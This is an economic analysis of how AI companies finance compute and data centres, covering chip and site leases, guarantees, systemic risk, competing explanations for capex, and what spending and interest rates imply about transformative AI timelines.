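Broadcom has in effect insured the A investors against a collapse in the price of used TPUs, and in return it gets to sell more TPU systems. If it has to pay out, its best customers will probably be in trouble at the same time. Epoch AI points out that the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B is the most that Broadcom's support can be worth to the A2 investors, since part of the gap reflects their being repaid first. On $24 billion, that upper limit is $660 million a year.

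The gap also gives a rough indication that lenders see a clear risk of default but don't think it probable. If the B notes would be worthless after a default, and investors demanded no extra reward for bearing risk, 2.75 points would compensate them for a 2.5% chance of default each year, or about 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, the chance would be about twice as high.

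Broadcom also helps Anthropic delay payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under a separate agreement in the contracts attached to the prospectus, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent on Broadcom equipment with notes instead of cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and is added to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion payment put off for three years becomes about $1.3 billion. The delay could rescue a company whose revenue comes a year late, the case that worried Amodei, but would only deepen the losses of one whose revenue never comes.

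Money from Google and Amazon is less helpful in a crisis, because Anthropic can count on it mainly when things are going well. Zinner reports that Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion. Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's arrives in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

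### Buildings with longer leases than chips

The TPUs will go into data centres that Anthropic rents from Fluidstack, a company that leases and operates sites. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five of them. At one, Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease and can extend it twice, by five years each time.

Those extensions are real options in the strict sense, because Fluidstack can keep a scarce powered site for up to 20 years but doesn't have to. TeraWulf, the developer that granted them, has to find another tenant if Fluidstack leaves after ten years. Their value depends on the rent in the later years. The extensions could become very valuable in a boom if that rent is fixed in advance, but if it follows the market, Fluidstack gets little more than priority over other tenants. In either case, they wouldn't help if demand collapsed in the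 third year, because Fluidstack would still owe seven more years of rent.

Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay. At Lake Mariner, it can take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt, and in return it received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The lenders still charge 7.75%, which Epoch AI attributes to their concerns about construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

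Meta's data centre in Louisiana, Hyperion, has a shorter lease but would be much more expensive to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, explains the arrangement in *Data Centers* (2026). In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for $2.5 billion, and their joint company borrowed $27.3 billion, about 90% of the cost. Meta will rent the site under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, and can leave at the end of any of them, starting in 2033.

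If Meta leaves, the joint company sells the site, and Meta has to make up any shortfall below a guaranteed value:

$$\text{Meta's payment} = \max(0,\; G - S)$$

Here $G$ is the guaranteed value at that date and $S$ is the sale price. The guarantee is large enough to repay the bonds. If $G$ were $25 billion in 2033 and the site sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion. Meta could leave without owing anything if the site sold for $25 billion or more.

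Meta can therefore stop using the site, but it is still exposed to a fall in the site's value. Leaving would cost Meta little if it had chosen a poor location or design but other companies badly needed data centres. In a general glut, when Meta would most want to leave, the site would sell for little and Meta would owe a lot under the guarantee. Blue Owl could lose its $2.5 billion. The bonds could fall in market price, but otherwise the bondholders lose only if Meta can't or won't pay.

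So the Louisiana lease is only a weak example of buying a site as an option. Meta's financing costs are about 1.2 percentage points higher than if it had borrowed in its own name, which adds $5.7 billion in interest over the life of the bonds. Part of what it gets in return is a better-looking balance sheet. Accounting rules let Meta leave out the later leases because it isn't sufficiently likely to renew them, and the guarantee because it isn't sufficiently likely to pay it, even though, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes, Meta is certain to do one or the other.

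### How a losing project can attract a builder

Because of limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they put in. If lenders bear any further losses, the owners may want to build something that loses money on average.

Suppose a data centre costs 100. The builder sets up a separate company, puts in 10 and has that company borrow 90. The data centre has a 40% chance of being worth 160 and a 60% chance of being worth 40. Its average value is therefore 88, so the project loses 12 on average, ignoring interest on safe loans.

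Lenders who know these odds will refuse the loan, because to break even they would need to get back 165 in the good case, when the whole data centre is worth only 160. They may still lend if they overestimate the chance of the good case or if a supplier guarantees the loan.

| Financing | Builder | Lenders | Supplier | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder pays for everything | −12 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
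| Lenders think success has a 60% chance, and ask for 123 back | +5 | −17 | 0 | −12 |
| Supplier guarantees the loan | +18 | 0 | −30 | −12 |

Financing changes only who bears the loss. In the last row, the builder keeps 70 in the good case and loses only 10 in the bad one, so it builds a project it would not have funded on its own.

A supplier might accept an average loss of 30 on a guarantee if it makes a profit of 35 on the equipment it sells to the project. It then gains 5 overall, and the data centre isn't a losing project, because much of its cost was the supplier's profit. If the supplier makes only 20 on the equipment, it should refuse. It might agree anyway if its managers care more about this year's sales than about a guarantee that may cost nothing for years. Limited liability therefore can't get a project that loses money overall built unless somebody underprices the risk.

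This theory best fits developers and neoclouds with thin equity. Anthropic's creditors could pursue all of its large cash reserves, so its owners have far more to lose than the builder in the example. Outsiders can't tell whether Broadcom charges enough for its guarantee without knowing its profit on the equipment. The theory doesn't fit Hyperion at all, because Meta is both the builder and the guarantor, so adding +18 and −30 brings it back to −12.

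### Who else could lose

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the financial risk is moving from the hyperscalers to pension funds, insurers and private lenders, and through them to ordinary savers. That isn't necessarily bad, because many of these investors borrow little and can absorb losses without having to sell everything at once. A stake in AI also partly protects people whose jobs AI might take. But the investors need to understand what they own, and complicated guarantees make that harder.

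The Bank of England shares this concern. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, its Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

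The $4 trillion is the total of debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains. It is not a forecast of losses, and the companies would want to make many of those purchases anyway. The Bank also found that recent falls in AI shares had done little damage to other markets so far.

Google's position is an example of "circular" financing. It sells compute to Anthropic, owns part of the company, has offered it more money and backs Fluidstack's rent. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a customer that owes it at least $121.3 billion, and its shares in Anthropic would collapse in value. It could also have to pay for half-empty buildings. Each arrangement may look reasonably safe by itself, but Anthropic's failure would hurt Google on all of them at once.

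### What companies can still stop

Spending is easiest to stop before a company has committed to it. A hyperscaler can cut its planned orders for 2028 without breaking a contract. Once it has signed, its ability to cut spending depends mostly on what the contract is for.

| Layer | Earliest exit if demand is weak | Who bears most of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips not yet ordered | now | chip makers lose sales they hoped for |
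| SpaceX compute | April and May 2027 | SpaceX |
| Leased TPUs | after five years | Anthropic, then the B investors and Broadcom |
| Cloud minimums | 2033 to 2036 | Anthropic, then the clouds |
| Lake Mariner | after ten years | Fluidstack, then Google and the lenders |
| Hyperion | 2033, with a guarantee to pay | Meta |

Some of Anthropic's power contracts are even longer, at 20 years. Companies have therefore kept the most flexibility in chips and the least in sites and power, although the option argument is strongest for sites and power. Landlords and power companies have to recover their costs over decades and will rarely reserve scarce capacity for a customer who might leave next year, so a company that wants the option to fill a site with chips later usually has to commit to many years of payments.

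Holding an empty site costs fairly little compared with the chips. If rent repaid the loans evenly over the first lease on each, Anthropic's TPUs would cost about $8 billion a year for five years, and the five Fluidstack buildings about $2 billion a year for ten. These figures leave out electricity and the developers' profits, but they suggest that a company could hold an empty site for perhaps a fifth of what it pays to fill and use one. When the TPU lease ends, Anthropic can decide again whether to buy chips, while the building leases will still have years left.

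The options explanation therefore works well for the decision to renew, but much less well for the decision to sign a five-year chip lease or a ten-year cloud minimum. If Anthropic really did plan for the 10th percentile, it expects to use the capacity in nine cases out of ten, so it doesn't need a way out of those contracts. Its fixed commitments make more sense as a cautious bet on growth than as a set of options.

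## How company behaviour separates the explanations

Contracts show what a company has promised, but its behaviour gives better clues to why, because each of the four explanations predicts a different response when conditions change.

| | Expectations | Options | Rivalry | Mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival announces a bigger budget | Little change, unless the rival may know something | Waits to see how the rival fares | Builds sooner or bigger | Copies the rival, or fails to allow for it |
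| Bad news about demand | Slows only if the long-run forecast changes | Quickly drops the next stage | Slows only if rivals do | Slows late, when money runs short |
| A competitor wants to rent compute | Refuses, unless the rent beats its own use of the chips | Agrees, on short terms | Refuses | Rents out what it can't use |
| Research or customers? | Research takes a large share | Small trials come first | Enough research to keep up with rivals | No clear pattern |
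| Who spends most? | Companies that expect most from AI | Companies that would struggle to expand later | Companies with most to lose | Companies with spare cash and secure managers |

A company may also build because customers are waiting, in which case none of the four explanations is needed. Copying a rival's budget doesn't show whether a company fears the rival or is following the crowd.

### After DeepSeek

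In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. Developers paid roughly one twenty-seventh as much to use it as OpenAI charged for o1-preview. Training its base model reportedly cost under $6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, but many investors concluded that the industry might need far fewer chips.

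*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier but not nearly as cheap.

| Share price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
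| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab | not listed | −35.1% |

Other news also moved shares on the same days, including company results and, in 2026, the US–Iran war, so Taboga doesn't treat these share moves as effects of the releases. But in 2025 the chip seller clearly fared much worse than the buyers. That makes sense if investors saw AI capex mainly as a cost that cheaper models might reduce.

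None of the four hyperscalers publicly cut its spending plans in response to R1. On their earnings calls, three of them went on to raise their plans for 2025 by about a fifth in total:

| Company | Plan for 2025, as of early February | Plan for 2025, as of late October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about $100 billion | about $125 billion |
| Alphabet | about $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |

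Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion in its fiscal year to June 2025, and spent about $88 billion.

This doesn't fit the options explanation well. R1 made it much less certain how much compute a good model would need, and a company that valued waiting could have paused for a few months to find out. The other explanations all fit. If AI will be worth trillions, cheaper training is a reason to spend more, because a given budget brings powerful AI closer. A strong new competitor is a reason to hurry. Managers who were overspending would have ignored the warning.

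Demand kept growing after R1 came out. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week at the time of the release and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. The four leading American labs' share of those tokens fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their closed models grew nearly fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. The hyperscalers were right to keep building, though they couldn't have been sure of that in February 2025.

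The release of Kimi K3 provided some evidence for the rivalry explanation. Within days, Moonshot had more demand than it could serve and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. A lab without enough compute can therefore lose customers just when it has a model they want. A large cloud company with long-standing customers, such as Microsoft, seems much less exposed to this risk.

### Microsoft gives up leases

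One hyperscaler, Microsoft, did cut back its planned data centre capacity in early 2025. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported in February that it had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they added that it had abandoned projects totalling about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. They thought Microsoft had more capacity coming than it expected to need, mostly because it had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work.

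Satya Nadella had given a similar reason for patience in a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that so much building would bring prices down, and said he was happy to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028. This is real options reasoning, because a company that waits can rent cheaply from others if they overbuild.

Microsoft's withdrawals are the best example of a hyperscaler treating planned capacity as an option. Microsoft learned that one very large customer would need less capacity from it, and dropped projects before paying for buildings or chips. A manager who only wanted a bigger company would have kept the projects. Microsoft continued to spend heavily elsewhere, so the withdrawals didn't mean it had lost faith in AI.

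According to TD Cowen, Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft abandoned abroad, and Meta took over some of it in the United States. Preemption theory predicts that rivals will take scarce sites as soon as someone releases them. But Microsoft presumably expected this and released the sites anyway, so it can't have thought that losing them to a rival would do it much harm.

Nadella's forecast of cheap capacity was wrong, at least up to late 2026. Microsoft was short of capacity within months. In September 2025 it agreed to rent $17.4 billion of computing from the neocloud Nebius, and in November another $9.7 billion from IREN, a former bitcoin mining company. At Amodei's rough figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 2 gigawatts would cost $20–30 billion a year to rent, or 15–23% of Azure's current revenue. Some of the abandoned projects would not have opened by now, and some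 may have been in the wrong places, but Microsoft probably still gave up a lot of revenue.

That doesn't make the decision irrational. The firm that waits in Pindyck's widget example also regrets it whenever the price goes up. But Microsoft's experience made the risk of waiting much easier to see. Its rivals could reasonably conclude that a company that gives up powered sites won't easily get them back, which may partly explain why none of them has made a similar retreat.

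### SpaceX rents Colossus to a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic. xAI had built it to train its model Grok, which competes with Anthropic's model, Claude.

SpaceX agreed to lease out the chips, so it must have thought keeping them was worth less than the original rent of $15 billion a year, even counting the harm a stronger Anthropic might do to Grok. Suppose it had believed that the winning lab would take a market worth $1 trillion, and that the lease would cut xAI's chance of winning by two percentage points. The expected cost of the lease would then have been $20 billion, and SpaceX should have refused. Either SpaceX didn't expect the winner to take everything, or it thought Anthropic would find the compute elsewhere.

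The lease is therefore evidence against deterrence as SpaceX's own motive. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have large cloud businesses to protect. SpaceX is the newcomer in that market, and the incumbents evidently didn't keep it out. Anthropic was already a customer of all three but needed more compute than they could supply.

Google's behaviour is better evidence against deterrence among labs. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, points out that Google sells Claude on its cloud alongside its own competing model, Gemini. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, and may care more about keeping Anthropic's business away from Amazon and Microsoft than about Gemini's market share.

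SpaceX's lease to Anthropic fits both the options and the mistake explanations. SpaceX may have built more than it could use, or it may have planned all along to rent out its chips until it needed them. It was also preparing to list its shares, and a tenant paying $15 billion a year made its prospectus more attractive. SpaceX has since more than doubled the capacity Anthropic will rent, so it no longer seems to be merely getting rid of a surplus.

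The lease also gives SpaceX some power over its competitor, because SpaceX can end the lease before the competitor's replacement capacity arrives, as Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). If SpaceX took the chips back in 2027 while compute was still scarce, the lease would look more like a move against a rival than it does today.

### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. In February, Amodei explained why the company was buying compute cautiously. He had been planning for growth of up to tenfold a year. At that pace, revenue would have reached about $23 billion by May, half the actual figure, so Anthropic ran badly short of compute.

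Most of what Anthropic did next can be explained without a change in its beliefs about powerful AI. It had customers it couldn't serve, so it rented Colossus, paid extra for short-term compute and signed long contracts. When Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion, it listed expanding compute "to meet growing demand for Claude" among the uses of the money.

The new money also removed a good reason for caution. In February Amodei's main worry was bankruptcy. By the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Somebody who refuses a bet that could ruin them may well accept the same bet once they are rich, even if their view of the odds hasn't changed.

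But some of the buying came before the surge in demand. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, more than five times its annualized revenue, and that investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before revenue took off. So Anthropic already expected very fast growth, and was cautious only compared with what its chief executive said about AI. Rivalry explains the timing less well than revenue and cash, which changed between February and the summer. Anthropic's competitors were already buying more compute in February, when Patel asked Amodei about it, and this didn't persuade him to match them.

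Knowing how much compute goes to research would help separate these motives, because customers pay for the compute that serves them, while research compute is a bet on the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier it spent $2.3 billion and took in $1.2 billion. Relative to revenue, this spending fell from about twice as much to 55%.

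That total covers both research and serving customers. The table shows what the total would imply if serving took the same share of revenue in both periods. The 15% and 40% are illustrative guesses.

| Serving cost, as a share of revenue | Research compute, first half of 2025 | Research compute, first half of 2026 | Research share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $2.2 billion | $6.5 billion | fell from 93% to 73% |
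| 40% | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion | fell from 80% to 27% |

In both cases, serving customers takes up a growing share of compute spending, as expected if demand was driving the purchases. But in the first case Anthropic also tripled its research compute and still spent most of its money on future models, which is what a lab with high expectations would do. In the second case it barely increased research compute. A small research share would still be ambiguous, because a lab that is short of chips may set research aside to keep its customers.

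By the autumn, rivalry had become a more important motive. Growth had slowed, and lower prices cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Sacra finds that many customers use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of only six to 12 months. In Weeds's model, a company has little reason to race for such a short lead.

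AI that speeds up AI research could make the lead last much longer. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to help build better ones, and the prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. PitchBook reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic puts into use. The November amendment to the prospectus, which Rijo quotes, warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

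This belief combines expectations and rivalry, so nobody could separate them by watching what Anthropic buys. If better models soon speed up research, the leader's advantage grows, so compute is worth more to a company that gets it early. Anthropic doesn't think any current model has reached the threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company also admits it failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time.

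A prospectus is only moderately good evidence of what a company believes. Managers can be sued for leaving out a risk, so they tend to list every risk they can think of, and a warning that the product may soon be extremely powerful also helps to promote it. The purchases are stronger evidence, but they may also be explained by a wish to cut costs. Anthropic told investors that its own long-term capacity will replace the expensive short-term compute. If long-term compute is a third cheaper, replacing all $5.0 billion of the third quarter's short-term compute would save about $1.7 billion a quarter, three times that quarter's operating loss.

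### What share prices add

If investors are well informed, share prices should react differently depending on why a company adds computing capacity. If the company raises its budget because it knows of strong demand, its own shares should rise. If the new capacity deters rivals, the rivals' shares should fall. If companies are in a defensive race that leaves them all poorer, all their shares should fall while chip makers' shares rise. If the spending is a mistake, the company's shares should fall and its suppliers' shares should rise.

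Amazon announced a $200 billion spending plan for 2026 in February, and its shares fell 5.5%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets See Divergence in Big Tech*. Reuters (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta also fell that day, while Microsoft rose slightly and Nvidia rose 7%. These price moves look more like the result of a mistake or a defensive race than of successful deterrence. But Amazon published its results at the same time, and its cloud business had been losing market share, so investors had other reasons to sell.

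*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University, studied five very large American technology companies between 2019 and 2025. It compared how each company's share price moved around its quarterly results with the move expected from the wider market, after allowing for earnings surprises. Shares did better when companies cut their capex guidance than when they left it unchanged or unclear. Raising guidance had no reliable effect, and neither did describing the spending as AI.

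Investors who like cuts presumably think companies have been spending too much, which supports the mistake explanation. The result is fragile, because five companies can't have made more than 140 quarterly announcements in seven years, and only some of those were cuts. Meta announced one of the cuts in early 2023, before the AI spending race began, together with a large share buyback. The lack of any reaction to increases doesn't have to mean the spending was a mistake, because investors may already have expected the increases, or the good news about demand may have offset the bad news about cost.

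Investors react more clearly to better AI than to more spending on it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models. It sorted American companies by how closely their share prices had moved with AI use in the previous 13 weeks. Over the three trading days around a release, shares in the most exposed companies returned on average about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in the least exposed. The gap was about 0.3 points for releases from less prominent developers.

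So investors seem to believe that better AI is valuable but doubt that the companies paying for it will capture that value. This is close to both the competition-neglect argument and Wang and Chen's point that spending to defend a cloud business can be necessary and still earn a poor return. Share prices can't separate the two explanations, because overbuilding disappoints shareholders whether the company did it out of fear or by mistake. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) adds that spending too little could also alarm investors, who might take it as a sign of weak confidence in AI. A manager who believes that has a reason to keep up with rivals even if falling behind would lose no customers.

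### The company that stayed out

Apple has more profit to defend than almost any other company, but it hasn't joined the race. Its capex in fiscal 2025 was about $13 billion, roughly a tenth of Amazon's. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes Apple as the notable exception among the largest technology companies. Apple's shares fell in June 2025, when its AI announcements disappointed investors enthusiastic about AI, but held up comparatively well around the turn of the year, when the same investors began to worry about a bubble.

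In the rivalry explanation, the pressure on a company to build depends on how much it would lose by staying out, not on how large its profits are, so the explanation doesn't imply that Apple should spend as much as Microsoft. Apple sells devices and can buy AI from others. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini. A cloud company can't do the same, because computing capacity is the product it sells. On this reading, Apple is the firm in the earlier two-firm example that keeps 8 instead of 3 when its rival builds, so it should let the rival build.

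Apple's restraint is also consistent with the other explanations. Its managers may expect less from AI, or they may be waiting for chips and models to get cheaper before deciding. Sceptics can point out that a large company did not follow the crowd and avoided disaster, which suggests that the others could have done the same.

Meta's spending is harder to explain by rivalry. Like Apple, it has no cloud customers to lose and could buy models from others, yet it plans to spend more than ten times as much as Apple did. Zuckerberg's high expectations for AI and his control of the company explain that difference better than any immediate threat to its advertising business. Eiswert (2026), in *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, an outlook from the investment firm T. Rowe Price, calls AI spending a competitive necessity and cites the option value of staying in the race. That may describe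 the industry fairly, but it doesn't explain why one company would spend $13 billion and another $140 billion.

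## What compute spending says about when transformative AI will arrive

Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, have two reasons to watch compute spending. The builders may know something about AI that outsiders don't, in which case their spending is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Compute also makes AI better, so spending on it contributes to progress. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same distinction to a crash. A crash might mean that investors had learned AI was further off than they thought, and it would also leave labs short of money to train new models.

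A company's motive for buying compute matters a great deal when its spending is used as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. But the motive hardly changes the spending's effect on that timing, because a chip bought out of fear of a rival trains a model just as well as one bought out of belief in transformative AI.

### How much an outsider can infer

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving early, say within ten years, and then learns that companies are spending heavily on compute. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

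$$P(E \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Here $E$ is early arrival and $H$ is heavy spending. The forecaster thinks heavy spending is 90% likely if early AI is coming. The answer then depends on how likely companies would be to spend heavily if it were not.

| Chance of heavy spending if AI isn't coming early | Working | New chance of early arrival |
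| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21) | 56% |
| 55% | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.385) | 41% |
| 80% | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) | 33% |

In the last row, rivalry would make companies build whether or not early AI was coming, so the forecaster learns almost nothing from seeing them build. The middle row is for a forecaster who considers the 30% and 80% figures equally likely. Its result is slightly below the midpoint of 56% and 33% because heavy spending is also evidence of rivalry.

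The 30% could be too low even without rivalry. A company that hopes for a tenfold payoff might build even if it thinks early AI is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) interprets the announced data centre investments as a bet that computing power will remain important. That is a much weaker belief than expecting transformative AI within ten years.

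The 90% may also be too high, since it assumes that companies can tell whether early AI is coming. Suppose they expect it in 70% of the cases where it is coming and 40% of the cases where it isn't, and that companies spend heavily 90% of the time when they expect it and 30% of the time when they don't. Heavy spending then has a 72% chance if early AI is coming and a 54% chance if it isn't, so the forecaster should raise the probability of early AI only from 30% to 36%. Even without rivalry, the evidence in this example is weak because the companies are often wrong.

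A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Much of the evidence that persuades companies to build is public, including benchmark results and the labs' revenue. Someone who has already used it in a forecast should update on the spending only to the extent that it reflects what the companies know privately, such as how well an unreleased model performs.

### Ten builders are not ten witnesses

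Even if one company's spending is weak evidence, a whole industry's may be strong evidence. *Information Revelation through Option Exercise* (Grenadier, 1999) studies what firms learn from watching one another invest. Each firm has some private information about what an investment is worth. A firm that drills an exploratory oil well or starts an office building reveals some of that information, because it would have kept waiting if its estimate had been poor. When a firm keeps waiting, others can infer that it hasn't seen anything good enough to act on.

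But Grenadier shows that a firm that learns from others can rationally ignore its own private information and do what they do, which economists call an informational cascade.

Suppose ten firms decide in turn whether to build. Each has a private signal about whether early AI is coming, and the signal is right 70% of the time. A firm builds if the signals for early AI that it knows about outnumber those against it, and it follows its own signal if the two are tied.

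1. The first firm gets a good signal and builds.
2. The second also gets a good signal and builds. Everyone can infer both signals, because a bad one would have made either firm stay out.
3. The third firm gets a bad signal. It counts two good signals against one bad one, so it builds anyway.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have built with either signal. It is in the same position as the third was, and so are all the firms after it.

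All ten firms build, but an outsider learns only two signals from this. Two good signals raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of early arrival from 30% to 70%, while ten independent ones would raise it to 99.95%. If early AI isn't coming, the chance that all ten firms build is 9% in the cascade, compared with about one in 170,000 if each had relied on its own signal.

Real companies don't decide one after another in a fixed order, and they also choose how much to build, which reveals more than a yes-or-no choice. But they hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their private information overlaps even when they don't copy each other. A forecaster should therefore give the most weight to companies with little reason to build besides their beliefs about AI. Meta has no cloud customers to keep, so its spending is better evidence of belief than Microsoft's, though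 that belief is largely Mark Zuckerberg's.

### What managers would have to believe

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer what AI companies believe from how much they spend. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar breaks even, and calculate how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify the total.

The calculation covers the four hyperscalers and Oracle. Together they spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter put the companies' spending over 2024–2027 at $2,452 billion, of which $1,090 billion is their own estimate for 2027. In their model, the best amount of capital to own rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity has multiplied by $B$,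 the companies have to build up to $620B$ and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years:

$$2452 = 620\,(1.75B - 0.75), \quad \text{so} \quad B \approx 2.7$$

If the 2.7-fold jump in productivity isn't followed by another, the model gives only about 5 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030, because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. That is a very large effect for one technology, but far smaller than an industrial revolution. Wachter and Wachter also have a scenario with 58 points of extra growth, which requires two more jumps of the same size. The spending to 2027 doesn't imply those later jumps. They give each a 50% chance because that expresses the greatest uncertainty and because industry forecasts vary so widely.

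They acknowledge that the inference fails if the spending is a bubble. It may also overstate companies' expectations if they are in a winner-take-all race, since each may be investing as if it will win more of the market than all of them can. To check this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, so every company still appears to expect a large one. The check doesn't cover defensive spending, however. A company that builds to keep its existing customers can justify the cost without any rise in productivity, but its spending would still count as optimism in the model.

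### The evidence from interest rates

Government bond prices could reflect expectations about AI without the distortion of rivalry, because people who lend to the government have no cloud business to defend. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill everyone. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

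The simplest version of the theory is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + d$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and $d$ is the yearly chance of extinction. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%.

Chow and colleagues define a good outcome from transformative AI as economic growth above 30% a year. The table shows what this formula implies for a 30-year bond if investors think growth might jump to 30% ten years from now and stay there.

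| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of an AI boom would barely raise the interest rate on a 30-year bond, though near-certainty would raise it unmistakably. In the boom, investors would be so rich that the bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them. They therefore price the bond as if it had a 10% chance of not paying, which adds only about a third of a percentage point a year to its rate. A similar chance of extinction would have much the same effect.

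In the blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The 30-year real yield on US government bonds was still only 2.7% in May 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's figures. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). On the simple theory, bond investors as a group can't be nearly certain of an AI boom, but they could easily think it has a 10% chance.

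The paper supports the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. But all these data cover only ordinary differences in growth, and AI might change who gets the income as well as how much there is.

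The economist Caleb Maresca has a model that reverses the prediction that faster growth will raise interest rates. If most of the gains go to people who own AI shares, the households that set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer, and will save more. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, which falls between the two, expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe rate rises by only about half a point because the future is so risky.

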